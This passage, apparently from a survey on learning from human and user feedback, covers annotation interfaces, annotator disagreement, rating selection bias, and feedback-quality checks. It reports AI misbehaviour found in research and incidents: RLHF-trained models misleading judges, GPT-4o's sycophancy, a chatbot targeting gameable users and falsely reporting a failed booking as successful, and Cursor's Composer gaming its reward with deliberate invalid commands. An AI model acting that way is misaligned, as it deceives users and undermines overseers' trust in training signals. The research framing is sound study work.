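The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each judged five pairs of answers on an ordinary page and five with DxHF. Their choices matched the labels in a public dataset from Anthropic 61.6% of the time on the ordinary page and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.03). Among the 138 people who had not given their certainty the top score, the gain was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the full group. Judgments with DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average.

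A gain of 4.7 points is about one more match in every 21 judgments, so each additional match took a little over six minutes of annotators' time. A laboratory could instead spend that time on second opinions, but the experiment doesn't show which would help more.

The experiment also measured agreement with earlier crowd workers, which Shi and colleagues call accuracy. Those workers had used an ordinary page, so an error stated confidently may have fooled them too. If DxHF helped someone spot such an error, their better judgment would have counted as a mistake. The experiment used only ten pairs, and the researchers had removed short answers and questions that required special knowledge. The gain might differ on other questions, especially those where annotators need the most help.

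In another experiment, 36 people used DxHF with and without some of its features. Their choices matched the labels 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without the links, and about 63% without the shading. Each person made three judgments with each version, so these rates amount to 72, 71 and 68 matches out of 108, and chance could easily explain the differences. People still rated the full version as the most useful.

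Some participants found the extra information distracting when the comparison was simple. Shi and colleagues also consider the design unsuitable for judging coherence, tone or style. An annotator can't tell from a list of claims whether a letter of condolence is warm.

### Where an interface can intervene

In the 2026 article, Shi uses DxHF as one example to illustrate a general five-stage model of how an interface affects feedback. The first three stages carry the agent's output to the person, and the last two carry the person's judgment back.

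| Stage | What the designer decides | InstructGPT | DxHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sampling | Which outputs people see | Four to nine answers from different versions of the model | Two answers from the same model or different ones |
| Visual transformation | What form the outputs take | A list of texts | Two lists of linked claims |
| Interactive display | What people can open or hide | Nothing | The claims or the full texts |
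| Analysis and interaction | How people examine the outputs | Read and rank them | Follow links, highlight and reorder claims |
| Feedback | What the software stores | Pairs from a ranking | One choice |

An engineer can use the stages to find where a bad judgment came from. Suppose the annotator mistakenly chooses the answer about the battery. Asking for a rating instead of a choice would change only the last stage, and the software would store the same mistake as a number. The annotator lacks information, so showing the relevant page of the robot's manual next to the answers would help. But if all the candidate answers attribute the problem to the battery, the fault lies in the sampling, and changing the display won't fix it.

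Shi suggests that additional AI models could summarize long outputs and mark possible problems for the annotator. But the summary could then determine which answer the annotator chooses. For example, Answer A might also tell the user to switch the robot off before cleaning its sensors. If DxHF scores this claim as barely relevant, it shows the text in pale gray, and annotators may skip the only safety advice in either answer.

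Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model behind DxHF could introduce its own bias. To limit this, they keep the claims close to the original wording, preserve their order by default, and let annotators open the full text at any time. But the full text helps only annotators who read it, and the researchers built DxHF partly because annotators often don't read long texts carefully.

Annotators' choices also varied less with DxHF, which Shi and colleagues consider an advantage. Annotators may have agreed more because they noticed the same real differences, or because the shading drew their attention to the same claims. An engineer could separate these explanations by shading claims at random for some annotators and checking whether their choices follow the shading. A stricter test is to plant a serious error in an answer, shade it gray, and count how many annotators still find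 it.

### Approval without correctness

When annotators can't tell whether an answer is true, training rewards answers that look true to them. A simulated robot similarly earned approval by holding its hand in front of the camera so that it appeared to grasp an object. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

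Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks and had people judge the answers before and after training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each choice was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to examine and run it. Judges earned more when they were right. The researchers trained the story model once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a reward model based on general comparisons of chatbot answers.

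| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three cases. The judges used the full three minutes for the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. After training, the model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the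 students wrote.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback because no person supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests, after finding that people tended to write simple tests.

Later work casts doubt on the story results. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training software cut each story off after 482 tokens, which left too little text to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The agent could therefore rarely find the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could only judge how good the argument sounded. In the post's repeat of the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

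The critics then gave the full stories to both the agent and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full text made a large difference, and the other changes seem to have mattered too. The critics repeated only the version with general chatbot comparisons, and they had no people judge the new answers. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but they didn't repeat that training.

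The same critique appears on the forum LessWrong as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with a reply from Wen's side. The reply defends the cuts as common in training software and says that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real judges, who have no time to check a long text.

People approved more wrong answers after the agent was trained, but the story experiments show this only for an agent that usually couldn't find the right answer and a reward model that couldn't check it. A designer can avoid repeating those conditions by putting the source next to the answer, giving annotators enough time to consult it, and offering a "can't tell" button like the one for clips.

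### When experts disagree

Experts with clear instructions may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. After practicing together for 90 minutes, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

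The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the limits of a chatbot clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for this. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C reported giving high scores only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their scores for those 163 answers average to 3, which suggests that the answers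 were mediocre by a shared standard, although neither psychiatrist held that view.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice or discussion would resolve such differences, because each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical philosophy. For this quality, though, designers might reduce the disagreement by asking separately on the form whether the answer is identified as coming from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both, and the designers could then decide openly how much each should count.

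No psychiatrist in the experiment rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. The correlation is also low when all the answers are similarly good, because there is little real difference to rate. The harm scores are hard to interpret because the article describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats C's high harm scores as a sign of greater concern.

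According to the article's summary, experts disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, however, they disagreed slightly more about answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of those answers differed from their average by 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for behavior related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Experts disagreed somewhat more about some of the most dangerous situations, but only by about a seventh of a point.

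### Three roles for an annotator

How the designers should handle such disagreement depends on why they asked the psychiatrists. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They can supply evidence about something independent of the designers' opinion, either a fact or the views of a community. Or they can have the authority to help decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

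| Role | Whom to select | Example of a question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As an error that the designers can correct |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | As a sign that someone is wrong |
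| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the result, so keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | As a conflict to settle by a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

If the psychiatrists are meant to extend the company's judgment, the company should decide whether a chatbot must identify itself as an AI and put that in the instructions. If they are supplying evidence about which answers lead people to seek help, their ratings are only predictions, and following up with users would be more informative. If they are meant to have authority, three psychiatrists are too few, and patients should also have a say.

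InstructGPT mostly used annotators to extend the designers' judgment. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such a filter would defeat the purpose of a representative panel, because it removes people for disagreeing.

Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement. Coyne classifies this as collecting evidence. But the researchers discussed hard cases with the workers in a shared chat channel, which made the evidence less independent. OpenAI also mixed roles when it asked applicants how well they could recognize sensitive speech about different groups.

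Instructions often leave unclear whose preferences annotators should apply. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator who likes short answers could follow this instruction by applying their own taste, guessing what most users want, or choosing what OpenAI would prefer. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often agree so little, but no experiment has tested this.

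Outsiders can rarely check how a laboratory handles these choices. Coyne's 2026 article describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind selected and instructed annotators, but its examples date from 2019 to 2022. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found that most major publications on training from human feedback gave no agreement figures in their methods sections. A company could therefore claim that independent annotators decided what its model may say, while overruling them whenever it disagreed. Coyne warns that the company might then appear less responsible for harmful answers, although it would still bear most of the responsibility.

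AI models now also do some of the ranking. In constitutional AI, a 2022 method, people write principles and a model applies them to the answers. The question of roles then applies to the people who write the principles. When designers write them, the model extends the designers' judgment. In a later variant, a representative group of the public chooses the principles.

Coyne recommends annotating different qualities of an answer separately. A company could set its chatbot's tone itself, ask qualified people about the dose of a medicine, survey a community about offensive language, and let a representative panel decide how to handle political controversies. This would cost more than a single comparison of overall quality. Someone would also have to decide how many points an accurate but offensive answer should lose, and Coyne does not say which role should govern that decision.

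### Instructions that annotators can question

Annotators in any of these roles may misunderstand their instructions, and designers may not find out if the annotators can't ask questions. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators working for IBM over about a year, ending in May 2025. Seven worked within the company and could message or call the researchers, while forty worked at an outside firm and could reach them only through an intermediary. Both groups wrote conversations with a chatbot that based its answers on documents. They also checked the passages it had used and corrected its answers, which is harder than choosing between two finished answers.

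Reviewers accepted 87% of the conversations from the annotators within IBM and 69% of those from the outside firm. The firm had rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations before this review, so the real gap was probably larger. Direct contact may not have been the main reason for the gap. The IBM annotators generally had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the outside annotators earned money only for accepted conversations. The IBM annotators were also the reviewers, and they may have preferred their own way of working.

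The study is more useful as an example of how to improve instructions. The IBM annotators had already asked the researchers about many of the problems that appeared in the outside firm's early conversations. The researchers used those questions to revise the guidelines and make video tutorials for the firm. Of ten outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations, three still described the steps in the wrong order, so practice alone did not clear up every misunderstanding.

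A laboratory that collects comparisons could similarly have a few people judge the first hundred pairs while talking to the designers, then rewrite the instructions before sending them to a larger group. How much the designers should say depends on the annotators' role. If the annotators are extending company policy, the designers can tell them which answer about the rug they would choose and why. The designers can explain what "helpful" covers to annotators who are supplying evidence, but should not reveal their own choice.

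## Learning from users' reactions in everyday use

People who use a chatbot at home get no instructions or pay for judging its answers. They click thumbs up or thumbs down when they feel like it, complain in their next message, or close the window. Companies can collect these reactions at almost no cost. Users also know things that paid annotators don't. For example, someone who asks about their robot vacuum can try the advice and find out whether it works. But people often react right after reading an answer, when they only know whether it sounds right.

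### What else a reaction could mean

| Reaction | What it suggests about the answer | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up | It helped | It flattered the user, or complied with a request it should have refused |
| Thumb down | It was wrong or useless | It was right but unwelcome, or it took too long |
| Heart or other emoji | The user liked it | The user was saying thanks or goodbye |
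| Rephrased request | It missed the point | The first request was vague, or the user wanted a second version to compare |
| Correction in conversation | It contained a mistake | The user is mistaken, or has added a wish they hadn't mentioned before |
| Abandoned session | The user gave up | The user had what they needed, or the doorbell rang |

A later event can sometimes show whether an answer helped. If a user leaves after one answer and asks the same thing the next day, the answer probably didn't help.

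### Who presses the button

Even if every thumbs up or thumbs down reflects the user's real opinion, users who give ratings may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 of them are pleased with it. If 2% of the pleased users press thumbs up and 10% of the 200 displeased users press thumbs down, the chatbot receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. About 56% of the ratings are negative, although 80% of the users are pleased.

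A company that knew both response rates could correct for them by dividing 16 by 0.02 and 20 by 0.10. Usually it knows only the presses. The conclusion then depends on k, the number of times likelier a displeased user is to press than a pleased one:

displeased users / pleased users = (negative presses / positive presses) / k

| Assumed k | Share of users who are displeased, given the same 36 presses |
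|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 11% |

Without an assumption about k, the presses only show that at least 20 people were displeased and at least 16 were pleased, so the displeased share could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. More data wouldn't narrow this range, because a million users with the same habits would also produce 56% negative presses.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot is safer, but only if the response rates stay the same. Suppose a new version apologizes so warmly that just 6% of displeased users press thumbs down. The negative share of ratings falls from 56% to 43%, although the same 200 people are displeased. Companies often compare versions in an A/B test, which assigns users at random. This makes the two groups alike, but it can't correct the error, because the new version itself changes how often displeased users press thumbs down.

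The company could instead ask a random sample of users and record how many don't answer. Asking can bias the answers too, as seems to have happened in the experiment with the crate-carrying robot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's personality. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

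According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update combined changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift.

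Giving more weight to the thumbs reward can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the frank answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from the thumbs reward, while the flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count a fifth as much as the main reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.78. If they count half as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00.

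Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in three ways:

- Offline evaluations, which use stored test questions, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

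The company trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. Training also used these ratings as a reward signal, so the tests were a poor check on it. An answer that wins undeserved approval does well in both.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

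### What outsiders could establish

Any ChatGPT user could see the flattery, and journalists later learned more about the decision to release the update. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In a syndicated copy of the investigation, Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees say that users in A/B tests preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

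The Decoder, summarizing the same investigation, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in testing. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct without the testers' reports.

The interviews also can't show that the thumbs reward caused the flattery. To test this, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without that reward and compare the results, but neither of its accounts reports such a comparison. The Decoder adds that the restored March version also had problems with sycophancy. If so, the reward added in April can't be the whole explanation.

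Independent research supports the weaker claim that people approve more of AI that agrees with them. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Myra Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided against the person, the models took the person's side 51% of the time. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either an affirming or a non-affirming AI. People trusted and preferred the affirming one, even though it made them less inclined to apologize.

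### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a reward for users' reactions. They then A/B tested the versions with real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

Users could react to an answer with a heart, and did so for about one answer in 1,000. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. People who enjoy chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and return more often, so this correlation doesn't show that better answers brought people back.

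The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart, using a million answers, 100,000 of which had received one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including good answers whose readers never use emoji. The model was still useful for predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

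In the final training, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3 in all three versions.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

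In Han and colleagues' results, the version of the model that received 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and its safety scores also fell. Their introduction nevertheless says that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model stayed helpful and safe. The 28% increase amounts to only 280 additional hearts per million answers, and the heart count doesn't show what users who left no heart thought.

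The smaller gain, 9.7%, has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Learning which users are easy to please

A chatbot could also learn to behave differently with different users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using only simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on that feedback over several rounds.

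In one setting, simulated users talked to a chatbot as if to a therapist about wishes such as returning to drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a "gameable" minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their wishes. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' wishes while behaving properly with the rest.

Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice, and the other two, the gameable users, approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone the same wins the approval of at most 98, while one that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it approves of and win over all 100. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but this targeting also appeared without those hints.

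In another setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. Adding examples of safe behavior didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

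The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions so that harmful answers would sometimes earn approval. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to identify such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The live cases of 2025 don't show this either. Meta broke its results down by type of conversation, not by type of user. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

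### Complaints as instructions

Some users tell the chatbot what they want changed, for example by asking it to label the y-axis of a plot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied comments from real users in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, while many LMSYS users came to try out and compare models.

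In one study, researchers labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Well over half of these messages contained feedback, which was rarely praise. When GPT-4o-mini labeled the same conversations, it caught only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In the LMSYS conversations, some of it came from people encouraging a model to carry out harmful requests.

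To test whether complaints are useful, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. It wrote one version after seeing the complaint and another from the original request alone. They then trained two small language models on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind from each of two collections of chats, which gave four comparisons. On a test of 80 short questions, the versions that used complaints led to better models in three comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On a test with longer and harder questions, they led to worse models in all four.

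One possible reason is that a complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a model shouldn't learn from it to give everyone vegan recipes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used an AI model to classify real comments, and it labelled 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

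They also argue that earlier work undervalued complaints because AI judges scored the results. To check, they planted errors in 2,000 good answers, so that they knew what was wrong, and had a model write the complaints. They then added 1,000 cases with complaints from real users. In each case, a model revised the answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it.

| | Problem fixed without the complaint | Problem fixed with the complaint |
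|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge often missed the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem. For the larger model, the judge preferred that revision in 55% of the cases with planted errors and in 34% of those with real complaints.

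The evidence from planted errors is strong because those complaints were correct by design. The figures for real complaints are less certain. A real complaint counted as "fixed" if the revision did what the user asked, which favors a model that has read the request. In a human check, agreement with the automatic verdicts on these cases was also weak (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). None of the revisions went into training, so the experiment doesn't show whether complaints make a model better for other users.

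### Reactions that are part of the work

A code editor can learn from its users without asking them for feedback. Cursor, a company that makes one, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

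0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to interrupt the programmer only if p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Every suggestion shown to a programmer gets some response, so using acceptance as feedback largely avoids the problem that only some users press a feedback button. But a programmer may accept a suggestion that is wrong but close enough to fix.

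In March 2026, Cursor disclosed that it also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

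Cursor's agent, Composer, learned to exploit at least two loopholes in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

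Cursor now counts invalid commands as failures, and it changed the reward after its monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits. It also runs a set of tests on each new version before release. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people with work to do notice when something goes wrong. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which ChatGPT's users seemed to like in the A/B tests.

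Meta relied on its safety reward and on keeping the weight on heart reactions low. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" still became almost three times as common. They also tried to remove conversations in which users had rewarded unsafe answers, but this made little difference.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures come from early measurements on live conversations, so they don't depend on users noticing the flattery. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to any one safeguard.

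OpenAI still learns from users' reactions. According to Knowt's study notes, *GPT-5 System Card*, the software that chooses a model for each request learns from users' preferences and from when they switch models. It also learns from measured correctness, which can counteract users' approval of wrong answers.

The next system card, for GPT-5.1, shows that a worse score on the new tests doesn't automatically stop a release. OpenAI reported that one of the new models did slightly worse than its October predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August version. The company released it and measured undesired responses during A/B testing.

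A company could test its safeguards more directly by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on a version trained without the reaction reward. It would have to compare these users with the rest on something other than reactions, such as whether the vacuum still stops on the rug a week later.

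## Checking the quality of feedback before training on it

By the time OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, user ratings had already shaped the model. An engineer can catch many faults earlier, while the feedback is still a file of answers. Suppose the vacuum's manufacturer wants to train a support chatbot and plans to buy 20,000 comparisons of possible answers. It can check a small batch first:

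1. Run a pilot with people from the group that will supply the feedback.
2. Show some items twice to see whether people answer the same way.
3. Mix in items whose right answer the company already knows.
4. Have several people judge the same items and measure how often they agree.
5. Look for a bias that they share.
6. Train a small model on the batch and judge it on the real task.

An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass the second step and, if colleagues have the same habit, the fourth as well.

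### Seven qualities and how they conflict

Metz and colleagues also derived seven measures of feedback quality from the literature behind their nine dimensions.

| Quality | Good feedback | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Lets people say what they mean | Ask how satisfied they are with the controls, or see which ones they choose |
| Ease | Takes little time and thought | Time the answers and ask about workload |
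| Definiteness | Comes with a record of how certain it is | Check what the log contains, and let people state their confidence |
| Context independence | Depends little on the surroundings | Vary the page, the order or the agent's skill, and compare answers |
| Precision | Stays the same for the same item | Repeat items |
| Unbiasedness | Has no errors that lean one way | Compare answers with a set labeled in advance |
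| Informativeness | Tells the reward model something new | Measure how far its uncertainty falls, or how fast the agent learns |

Improving one quality of feedback often worsens another. If the manufacturer lets annotators mark every wrong sentence instead of choosing an answer, they can express more and the model can learn more from each task, but the work is more tiring and their feedback will vary more. Adding a second source of feedback can correct a bias in the first, but when the two disagree, the engineer needs more data to decide which is right. Metz and colleagues suggest favoring informative feedback when only a few experts can judge a task, and simple controls when almost anyone can.

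### The pilot and its questionnaires

The pilot should use the real annotation page, last as long as a normal shift, and involve the people who will do the annotation. If they will be judging a robot vacuum, for example, the engineers who designed it would be poor substitutes because they know why it stops on dark rugs.

Researchers often measure how easy a task is with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at a NASA research center in the 1980s. After the task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance (Sermuga Pandian and Suleri, 2020, *NASA-TLX Web App*). In the original version, they also choose which factor in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. These choices determine how much each rating counts toward the total.

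*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) defends this weighting step because the weights show where each person's workload comes from. An annotator bothered mainly by time pressure needs a longer time limit, while one bothered by mental demand may need shorter answers to read.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) measures how easy people find a system to use. People say how far they agree with ten statements, half favorable and half unfavorable, and the software converts their answers to a score from 0 to 100. Someone who is neutral about every statement scores 50.

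Both questionnaires measure the person's experience, which can be pleasant even when the data is useless. An annotator who always clicks the left answer will finish early, report a low workload and find the page easy to use. In the experiment with the crate-carrying robot, workload scores did not show that requested feedback was less informative. People also usually fill in NASA-TLX only after a session, as *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes, so they give one rating for the whole session. If the score is high, the engineer can compare repeated items from the start and end of the session to see whether tiredness changed the answers.

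### Repeated items and known answers

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating items in three ways: unchanged in a later session, in different words, and in a different order. The paper tries the first two on existing datasets in which people had scored answers or requests on a 100-point scale.

In the first dataset, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored identical answers at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these, the person had no real opinion to report. One annotator had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In the second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

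The manufacturer could leave greetings out of the comparisons and rewrite questions whose wording changes the answers. Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests, because the consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful on average. They consider this a sign that inconsistency biases the results. But the ratings of someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much, so the filter may partly select for strict annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish whether the filtering improves reward models.

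Asking people to explain their choices is a weak check on feedback quality. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared chatbot answers and then justified some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of those cases they didn't object. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't confirm that the stored choice is the one the person meant.

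Items with known answers can catch annotators who aren't paying attention. For example, an engineer might take an answer that agrees with a vacuum's manual and pair it with a copy that contains a planted error. Ten such pairs are too few to judge one person by. If passing requires eight correct answers, someone guessing will pass about 5% of the time, but someone who is right 84% of the time will fail about 21% of the time. Using more of these pairs, spread over several sessions, is fairer.

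Items with known answers also test only for the kinds of error the engineer thought of. In *WarBias* (2026), annotators checked sentences for a test of stereotypes about war veterans and displaced people. In the second round, they caught 79.8% of planted errors. But they had no common standard for ordinary items. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether to accept them only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

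### What agreement can hide

Suppose two annotators compare the same pairs of answers about the vacuum, and each chooses the left answer half the time. They agree on 73% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50%, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It doesn't show how often the annotators are right. To estimate that, the engineer has to assume something about their errors. If each annotator errs at the same rate e, and one person's errors have nothing to do with the other's, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

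(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

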